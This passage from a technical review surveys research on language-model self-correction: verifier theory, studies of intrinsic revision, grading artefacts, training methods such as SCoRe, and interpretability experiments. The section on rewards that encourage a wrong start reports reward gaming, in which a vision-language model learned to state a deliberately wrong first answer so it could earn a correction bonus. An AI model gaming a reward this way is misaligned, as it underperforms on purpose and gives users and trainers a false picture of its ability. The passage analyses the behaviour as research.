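The theorem describes a problem that takes n steps, where one wrong step ruins the answer. Let μ be the chance that the model proposes a right step. Without checking, the model reaches the right answer with probability μⁿ. With checking, let e₋ be the chance that the verifier rejects a right step and e₊ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A proposal is then right and accepted with probability μ(1 − e₋), and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − μ)e₊. Since the model tries again after every rejection, the step it finally keeps is right with probability

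μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

This is greater than μ exactly when 1 − e₋ is greater than e₊, that is, when the verifier accepts right steps more often than wrong ones. This condition appears in the theorem as e₋ + e₊ < 1, and any verifier that does better than chance satisfies it.

Even a poor verifier can make a large difference over many steps. Suppose each proposed step is right with probability μ = 0.9, and the verifier rejects 20% of right steps and accepts 40% of wrong ones. Each accepted step is then right with probability 0.72/0.76, or about 94.7%. Over ten steps, the verifier raises the chance of a right answer from 35% to 58%.

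The theorem assumes unlimited computation, so it doesn't account for the extra proposals needed when a verifier rejects right steps. A verifier that rejects 90% of right steps and accepts 5% of wrong ones has the same two-to-one ratio of acceptance rates as the first verifier, and therefore the same accuracy of 58%. But by Yu and colleagues' formula for the expected number of proposals, n/[μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊], the first verifier needs about 13 proposals for ten steps and the second about 105. When computation is limited, rejecting right steps can therefore be worse than accepting wrong ones.

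The simple condition also assumes that a rejection doesn't change the chance that the next try succeeds. In practice, a rejected step may be a sign that the model handles the current position poorly, which makes its next proposal less likely to be right. Yu and colleagues show that the verifier must then reject fewer correct steps than the theorem allows.

#### Going back to an earlier step

In the basic method, accepting a wrong step makes the attempt fail, because the model can only continue from that step. Yu and colleagues therefore also study a *trace-back* version. If the verifier rejects m proposals in a row from the same position, the program also rejects the step that led there and returns to the most recent position with attempts left. A person solving a Sudoku does the same when they undo a guess that leaves no valid move.

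The model may abandon a good position after a run of unlucky rejections. Let α be the chance of a rejection at a position from which the answer is still reachable, and f the chance of a rejection at a position already ruined by a mistake. By the theorem, trace-back beats the basic method on sufficiently long problems if and only if f > α and m > 1/(1 − α). The first condition means that rejections are more likely at ruined positions than at sound ones. The second means that m attempts at a sound position produce more than one accepted step on average. With the first verifier above, α is 0.24, so m = 2 is enough. With the second, α is about 0.9, so m must be at least 11. On short problems, trace-back may do worse even when both conditions hold.

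#### Multiplication and Sudoku

Yu and colleagues trained Transformers with 1, 4 and 16 million weights from scratch. For multiplication, the model rewrites an expression without changing its value. To multiply 23 by 45, it can start with 23 × 45 + 0, remove the 5 to get 23 × 40 + 115, and then remove the 4 to get 23 × 0 + 1,035. For Sudoku, each step fills in some of the blank cells. A rule-based program labelled the models' own steps as right or wrong, and the models learned to predict these labels. Some models learned to predict one label for a whole step, and others learned to predict one for each part.

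Learning to check also made the models better at proposing steps, even when they didn't use the checks while answering. In multiplication, the single label helped the two smaller models most, while the detailed labels helped the largest model on numbers longer than any it had trained on. Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra task improved the models' internal representations.

Using the checks raised accuracy further on the harder problems of the kind seen in training, except for the smallest models. The 1-million-weight multiplication model with a single label rejected so many correct steps that its accuracy fell sharply. Trace-back helped in Sudoku but not in multiplication, as the theorem suggests. A wrong digit in a Sudoku grid often causes a visible conflict, so ruined positions are easy to recognise. A wrong running total in a multiplication looks like any other number, so the model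 would have to redo all the earlier steps to detect it.

The best Sudoku model, with 4 million weights, performed as well as OpenAI's o3-mini, and the best multiplication model, with 16 million, beat DeepSeek-R1 on numbers of up to eight digits. Both large models are now old, and neither had special training for these tasks, so the comparison mainly shows how well a tiny network can perform when the task is narrow and the labels are exact.

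Yu and colleagues then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. Accuracy rose on hard problems of the kind seen in training but hardly changed on longer multiplications. The models rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones, so they did not become better verifiers overall. This tradeoff helps in training because the number of steps is limited and rejections use them up. A network can also learn it easily by adjusting a few weights in its output layer.

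When checking was optional, reinforcement learning also made the models check their work much more often if the sampling temperature during training was 1.25, but not if it was 1. A higher temperature makes a model's choices more varied. More frequent checking after reinforcement learning is therefore not evidence that the checks have become more accurate.

### The dispute over intrinsic self-correction

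The best-known evidence against intrinsic loops in language models is the 2023 study by Huang and colleagues. On 200 GSM8K problems, one round of self-correction reduced GPT-4's right answers from 191 to 183. Reitich points out that these totals only loosely constrain the rates at which GPT-4 repaired wrong answers and spoiled right ones. It may have repaired anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers, while spoiling between eight and 17 right ones.

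At such a high starting accuracy, the two-state model requires c to be about 21 times e to keep accuracy from falling. The loop lowered accuracy on this test, but GPT-4 could repair some of its mistakes. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to leave correct answers unrevised, the number correct rose from 191 to 195, so GPT-4 repaired four of its nine errors.

Later work partly confirmed and partly limited their conclusion. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found that many studies had exaggerated the benefits of self-correction through impractical set-ups or unfair comparisons. It found no earlier study that showed successful self-correction with feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks exceptionally suited to it. It did find good results with reliable external feedback and with large-scale fine-tuning.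 By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy rose over five rounds of intrinsic self-correction. Their results for Llama3-8B need not conflict with those for GPT-4, which started from a much higher accuracy.

A 2026 comparison on mathematics problems shows this dependence on the starting accuracy. *BiVerify* (2026) reports how Self-Refine, the loop of answer, comment and revision from 2023, changed the accuracy of newer models in seven settings:

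| Before | After Self-Refine | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 22.9% | 39.4% | +16.5 |
| 36.5% | 36.5% | 0 |
| 37.6% | 41.2% | +3.6 |
| 38.8% | 53.5% | +14.7 |
| 44.1% | 50.6% | +6.5 |
| 50.6% | 60.6% | +10.0 |
| 88.8% | 83.5% | −5.3 |

Accuracy fell only in the one setting where it started high. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), Self-Refine corrected 17.3% of wrong answers and made 4.5% of right ones wrong across four models, which raised accuracy by 8.1 points to 50.3%. At these rates, revision breaks even at a starting accuracy of 17.3/(17.3 + 4.5), or 79%, and lowers accuracy above that, which fits the pattern in the table.

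Strong models may face a second disadvantage. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that their errors are "deeper" and harder to correct than those of weaker models. If so, c falls as accuracy rises, even though a more accurate model needs a higher c to break even.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested whether weak models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, could write useful hints for themselves. Each model saw its failed reasoning and the right answer, wrote a hint that was not supposed to reveal the answer, and then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, and gains tended to be smaller when hints were longer. Some of this gain may be due to chance, because the models retried only questions they had got wrong, so retrying could not lower the score. The models did not see their earlier attempts when they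 retried, so the test does not show whether they could repair a mistake they could see.

### Reviewing a decision twice

Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Sci∏vot*, measured what happens when current models review the same decision twice. They collected 248 decisions from research projects in which a senior researcher had corrected an AI agent's plan. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, read each project's records up to that moment and chose between the agent's plan and the corrected one. Each model judged every case with the two plans in both orders, then reviewed its choices twice without being told whether they were right, giving 2,480 answers at each stage across the five models.

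| Stage | Wrong made right | Right made wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | – | – | 39.2% |
| First review | 422 | 302 | 44.0% |
| Second review | 264 | 305 | 42.3% |

In the first review, the correction rate c was 28% and the error-introduction rate e was 31%. If these rates had stayed the same, the second review would have raised accuracy to 46%. Accuracy fell instead, because c had dropped to 19% while e had dropped only to 28%. These models, unlike those in Yang and colleagues' experiment, continued the same session, so their earlier reasoning stayed in context and could influence later rounds.

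The gain in the first review is also weaker evidence of insight than it looks. The models changed a slightly larger share of their right answers than of their wrong ones, and accuracy rose only because they had more wrong answers to begin with. There were just two options, so changing the same number of answers at random would have gained about 157 right answers, compared with the models' 120. Nearly all of the net gain came from one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, whose accuracy rose from 29.2% to 52.0% and then fell to 42.7%.

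The starting accuracy is low partly because Sun and colleagues kept only decisions on which models' answers varied, so the figures do not measure how often models misjudge research plans in general. A review can also undo an earlier correction. In one project, a small language model had scored zero on several groups of programming tasks. The agent's plan was to try a larger model, while the researcher's was to check the scoring program, which turned out to have skipped the step that extracts answers from the text. Claude Opus 5 first chose the larger-model plan, then questioned the scoring and switched to the researcher's plan, which was correct. In its second review it switched back, relying on a premise that the project's code contradicted.

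### Answers that the grader could not read

A similar fault can distort measurements of self-correction. Grading programs usually mark an answer wrong if they can't find it in the model's text. Suppose a model reaches its output limit in 20 of its 100 first attempts, and in 15 of those it had already worked out the right answer but not stated it. If the review gives it room to state those answers, measured accuracy rises by 15 points, although the model has not revised any answer.

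Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated the effects of formatting from real changes of answer. They split each change in accuracy into a part from questions where the grader could read both the first and second answers and a part from questions where it could read only one. Their main experiments covered 29 combinations of model and task, using Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models with up to 12 billion weights. In 12 combinations, the grader failed to read a meaningful share of the answers, and formatting affected measured accuracy more than changed answers did. Changing the prompt could turn an apparent loss into an apparent gain, because the prompt determined which of the two answers was more likely to be unreadable.

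To test the cause directly, Chen and colleagues forced the models to state an answer in a fixed format from reasoning they had already written. This removed a median of 71% of the difference between the total change in accuracy and the part due to changed answers. In five tests of two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, measured accuracy rose by up to 27.5 points, but the net effect of changed answers was exactly zero each time. These tests were smaller, so their results are less certain. The smallest Qwen models, with 0.8 and 2 billion weights, often changed readable answers, but frequently for the worse.

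Some of what this method counts as formatting may be real progress. If a model runs out of tokens mid-calculation, a second attempt may let it finish. But a longer first attempt could do the same, so a fair test has to give the loop and a single attempt the same total number of tokens.

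## Whether training produces the ability that theory allows

The proofs about self-correction show only that suitable weights exist. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to make the training text more probable or to increase the model's reward. It may not reach suitable weights if the text rarely shows corrections, or if the model can get the same reward without learning to correct itself.

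### Text without repairs

Language models first learn by predicting ordinary text, from which writers have usually removed their mistakes. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that someone who notices an error while writing an article deletes the line.

The example conversations used in later training have the same gap. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) counted words such as "wait", "but", "however" and "hold on" in eight datasets. In the five ordinary ones, the median example contained none, while in two large collections of text from reasoning models the medians were 30 and 170. The count is only a rough measure of self-correction, because "but" and "however" have other uses.

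Tsui then placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own answer, and let the model continue. A model might correct "1 + 1 = 3" in a user's message but leave it uncorrected in its own answer. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the average "blind spot" was 64.5%. With a blind spot of that size, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own answer. The expressiveness proofs don't predict this gap, because in them an attempt has the same effect whoever wrote it.

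Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections cut the blind spot by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3% without training, so the models could evidently already correct many of these errors. But every item in the test contains an error, so the test can't measure how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer. Planted errors are also easier to catch than natural ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

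### Planting errors in the training text

Ye and colleagues trained small models from scratch on text that contains repairs. The text consisted of artificial word problems in which each quantity depends on others, and the typical mistake is to start calculating a quantity before the ones it depends on are known. Solutions sometimes named such a quantity too early, followed it with a marker for going back, and then continued with a valid step.

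The models trained on problems that take up to 15 operations. On problems with 23 operations, the model trained on error-free text reached 78% accuracy, and the model trained on text with a 50% chance of a planted error at each step reached 94%. Both trained on the same number of tokens, so the one trained with errors covered fewer problems. It didn't matter much whether training skipped the wrong steps or taught the model to predict them too.

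Training on planted errors did not teach the models to make many more mistakes. With a 20% chance of planted errors, they retried fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, and accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose by 10 to 14 points. These few retries could account for the whole gain, but the averages don't show how much came from retries rather than better first choices.

Detecting an error was much easier than repairing it. A simple classifier that read the internal vectors of a model trained only on correct solutions predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. On the model's mistakes, the classifier was correct about 60% of the time. Retrying a step when the classifier flagged an error raised the model's accuracy only from 78% to about 80%.

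Adding the corrections later with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, did not teach the models to correct their errors either. Fine-tuning all the weights worked, but took as much training as starting from scratch on the text with corrections. Tsui got a large effect from LoRA, perhaps because those models had already been trained on varied text and could correct the same errors when a user made them. Ye and colleagues' models had no corrections in their training data before fine-tuning.

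### Learning from someone else's mistakes

A model can also learn from pairs of wrong and right answers, as Welleck and colleagues' corrector did. The wrong answers come from whichever model produced the dataset. Training changes the mistakes a model makes, so the corrections it has learned may not fit the new ones.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) observed this directly in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on pairs built from its own earlier answers. During training, it became better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts but worse at correcting the new ones it wrote. Gemini 1.0 Pro had the same problem in a programming test. Training on pairs raised its success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but after this training, revising its own programs lowered their accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

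Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model practises on its current attempts. But on the training questions, the model may earn as much reward by writing the best first answer it can and repeating it as by learning to correct its mistakes. In Kumar and colleagues' first experiments, the model soon stopped changing its answers.

Their method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages. In the first, the model earns reward for its second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answer close to what the original model would have written. In the second, both answers earn reward, and the second also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Repairing an answer earns an extra α, and spoiling one costs α. The results on 500 mathematics problems were as follows, with both kinds of change given as shares of all problems:

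| Training | First answer | Second answer | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Examples of its successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Revision lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised the SCoRe-trained model's by 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points. Of this, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The trained model mainly learned when to leave an answer alone, though it also had fewer wrong answers to correct.

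### Rewards that encourage a wrong start

A bonus for corrections can also encourage a model to make mistakes. Under SCoRe's formula, two right answers get a total reward of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one gets 1 + α. If α is greater than 1, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, starting with a wrong answer gets the larger reward. Their model's first answers improved, so it didn't learn to do this.

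Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, trained a vision-language model to answer each question about an image twice in one response. The model received a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong first answer and 0.75 for giving two right answers. After about 200 training steps, it began to reason correctly, state a wrong first answer, and then correct it.

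Without a bonus, the model had few examples of repair to learn from. When Ding and colleagues added "Wait" to the answers of a version already trained to reason, 0.3% of the answers changed from wrong to right and 0.2% from right to wrong. They created more examples of repair by recombining responses. If a model writes eight responses to a question, each with a first and a second answer, there are 64 ways to pair a first answer with a second. If four of the first answers are wrong and four of the second answers are right, 16 of these pairs show a repair.

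The researchers also trained the model on second answers alone before training it on both answers. Across seven tests, the finished model scored an average of 9.5 points above the original, but only 1.0 point above the best model trained with standard reinforcement learning. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on teaching the model to correct itself.

Assigning rewards is even harder in longer loops. *Learning to Correct* considers up to K attempts with an exact verdict after each, and shows that simply weighting the attempts by whether they passed gives biased gradients. On average, the updates don't point in the direction that most increases the chance of success within K attempts.

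### One correction in training, many in use

SCoRe trained models to revise an answer once. *Learning to Self-Correct through Chain-of-Thought Verification*, a 2025 study of 3-SAT, also used reinforcement learning to train a model on a single revision, and found that the model kept improving when it revised repeatedly. The model checked each proposed solution in writing and used its assessment to propose another. When the written checks were good, the model did better over k turns than pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k independent attempts is right, as though a perfect judge had picked the answer. The model had no such judge.

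Uwe Schöning's 1999 algorithm shows why a failed attempt can be useful here. It starts from random values, finds a clause that they don't satisfy, and flips one of its three variables. At least one of the three must be wrong, so the flip has at least a one-in-three chance of bringing the values closer to a solution. For n variables, a run of 3n flips succeeds with probability about (3/4)ⁿ, ignoring polynomial factors. If there is only one solution, a random guess succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. With 20 variables, these probabilities are about 1 in 315 for a run of 60 flips and 1 in a million for a guess.

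The study doesn't establish that its model searches in this way, but it shows that training on one correction can carry over to several rounds on a problem where a model can check an answer exactly, clause by clause. Such a check is rarely possible for mathematics in ordinary language.

### Training the verifier

A verifier trained on final answers can learn whether a solution is wrong, but not where the error is. To get around this, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, showed a small model a correct solution next to its own wrong one and asked what had gone wrong. They kept only the critiques that led to a right answer, then trained the model to write critiques and corrections without seeing the correct solution. The trained model improved on the original model by 14.6% on average when GPT-4 decided which answers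 to revise, but struggled when a small verifier trained on the model's own solutions decided.

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) applies the same idea to the verifier. Two copies of a model judge an attempt, but only one, the teacher, sees the reference solution. The other copy, the student, writes a comment, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. The student thus gets guidance on comments it would actually write. Training the student to imitate comments written by the teacher brought no gain, which Wu and Raghunathan attribute to the same kind of mismatch that Kumar and colleagues found. A reward for correct verdicts completes the training, after which the verifier works without reference solutions.

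They used Qwen3-8B to write answers and trained another copy of it as the verifier. For the hardest group of science questions, they chose ones that the model had failed in all 32 trial attempts. The table shows accuracy with and without the correction loop:

| Set-up | Hardest questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
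| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no verifier | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The comparison with the untrained verifier matters most because both loops have the same design and use the same model to write answers, whereas the larger models made only one attempt each. Gains on mathematics were smaller. After 20 rounds, accuracy on hard problems was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one.

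In a separate test on mathematics, Wu and Raghunathan found that the verifier's comments helped beyond what correct verdicts alone achieved. They replaced the verifier's verdicts with correct ones and varied only the comments. On hard problems, the untrained verifier's comments added 5.2 points over a bare statement that the answer seemed wrong, and the trained verifier's comments added another 3.2.

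Revision also worked better than choosing from the same number of independent answers. The exception was a model trained with reinforcement learning only to get its first answer right, which had never learned to use feedback.

### When the model is its own teacher

The methods so far rely on known answers during training. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, asked how much a model can learn from its own judgement alone. They used logic puzzles in which each islander either always lies or always tells the truth. The model attempted a puzzle, judged its attempt and revised it. When it rejected an attempt and accepted the revision, training taught it to prefer the revision. The results in the table come from training on puzzles with two or three islanders and testing on puzzles with up to eight.

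| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Own verdicts on revisions | True labels on single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 7.8% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The gap between training on a model's own verdicts and training on true labels nearly closes for the largest model, but the comparison isn't exact because only the models trained on their own verdicts learned from revisions. Qi and colleagues also compare the 4-billion-parameter model's 42.2% from its own verdicts with 53.3% from true labels. This makes the gap look larger because the 53.3% comes from two stages of training, first on puzzles with two or three islanders and then on puzzles with four or five. The model reached 44.8% when it trained on its own verdicts in the same two stages.

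These tests measure single answers after training, so they don't show whether the models became better at correcting themselves. In the simpler version, where the model judged its answers without revising them, training raised single-answer accuracy but hardly changed the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right. The model seems to have become more likely to give correct answers it could already find.

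### Better revisions or better first answers

Learning to correct can improve the first answer too, which makes it easy to give revision too much credit. The table separates the two effects for several training methods:

| Comparison | Change in first-answer accuracy | Change in what revision adds |
|---|---|---|
| SCoRe against no extra training, mathematics | +7.4 points | +15.6 points |
| SCoRe against no extra training, programming | −1.3 | +9.2 |
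| Training inside a loop with the model's own feedback | +6.1 | +2.9 |
| More reflection in the training examples | +3.75 | +0.3 |

The large figure for SCoRe on mathematics is partly due to how much revision lowered accuracy before the training. Kumar and colleagues also trained a model only on single attempts, and it got 61.8% right on its first answer. SCoRe got 64.4% right on its second, so learning to correct added 2.6 points over the simpler training, but the model had to answer twice.

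The third row comes from an experiment in which Wu and Raghunathan continued training a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. In the new training, the model revised its answers using its own feedback and received a reward if the final answer was right. This improved even its first answers, before any feedback, whereas further ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain.

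The last row comes from *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned two models on correct solutions cut off after the first statement of an answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Every dataset had 28 million tokens. Models trained on the longest solutions were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest, and nearly all of the gain came from more accurate first answers.

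They also examined eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. Over 90% of the passages between one stated answer and the next left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first stated answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. However, this method counts only corrections made after the model has stated an answer. If the model fixes a wrong carry halfway through a calculation, the fix counts as part of the first answer, as would every retry in Ye and colleagues' experiment.

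Practice at checking may improve first answers for another reason. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to check its answers improved its ability to produce them about as much as ordinary training did. Training it to produce answers, however, did not improve its checking to a similar degree. Yu and colleagues also found that training their tiny models to check answers improved the answers they produced.

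### Inside Llama 3.3

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) looked for correction mechanisms inside Llama-3.3-70B, which has no special training in self-correction. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal vectors into features that often correspond to recognisable topics. They then pushed the model off topic by strengthening a feature unrelated to the question at every token. In one case, the model answered a question about probability by describing body positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability.

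The model restarted in 7.4% of such responses and improved in 3.8%. It never restarted in 7,892 trials without the disturbance, so the experiment doesn't show how the model handles ordinary errors.

McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features that distinguished answers to the question asked from answers to a different question. In responses that the model later corrected, these features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in responses without a correction. Their activity fell once the correction began, but stayed about twice as high as in responses without one. Switching off all 26 cut the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features didn't reduce successful corrections. The features contribute to restarts, but most restarts still occurred with them switched off.

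The model can restart an off-topic answer without detecting the disturbance itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an undisturbed copy of the model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. This fits the theory's basic assumption that a network can react to an earlier attempt just by reading it.

The experiment gives much less evidence about the particular mechanisms in the proofs. The 26 features track whether text fits a question, and about half are more active when it does. The results don't show the network ranking attempts by score, averaging them, or choosing among methods. Testing the two-head construction for regression would require switching off heads that follow the scores and checking whether revisions stop improving.

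Training can also make a model attempt corrections more often without making it better at them. When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on artificial corrections, it restarted its answers more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

### How much training would be enough

A theorem about learning would give the number of examples or training steps that is enough to find good weights. The main theorems on correction don't do this. They use weights constructed by hand or, like the theorem of Yu and colleagues, take a verifier's error rates as given. The "sample complexity" in the title of Baihe Huang and colleagues' paper is the number of answers drawn from an already trained model, not the number of training examples. In July 2026, *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*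 noted that existing methods for improving self-correction lacked a formal explanation of why writing a token makes a model less able to detect that the token is wrong.

Self-correction fits poorly with standard learning theory, which usually assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. As a model learns to correct its attempts, the attempts it will have to correct also change. A useful bound would have to account for these changes in the model's mistakes and for the possibility that it stops revising.

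The five-cup example shows how much intermediate steps can matter. Suppose a program must learn a table of 1,200 entries that gives the next order of the cups for every current order and swap. If it sees the correct order after every swap, it can fill in the table one entry at a time. If the swaps are random, it needs about 9,200 of them to see every entry, or nine to ten lists of 1,000 swaps.

A program that fills in a table learns almost nothing from long lists if it is told only whether its final order was right. A table that gives the right result 99% of the time at each step gets through 1,000 swaps without error only about once in 23,000 tries, while guessing among the 60 possible final orders succeeds once in 60. A nearly perfect table would therefore earn almost the same reward as a useless one. With ten swaps, the nearly perfect table makes no error 90% of the time, so short lists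 give a clear signal. This calculation doesn't cover training a Transformer's weights, but Merrill and Sabharwal's networks also had to start with short sequences.
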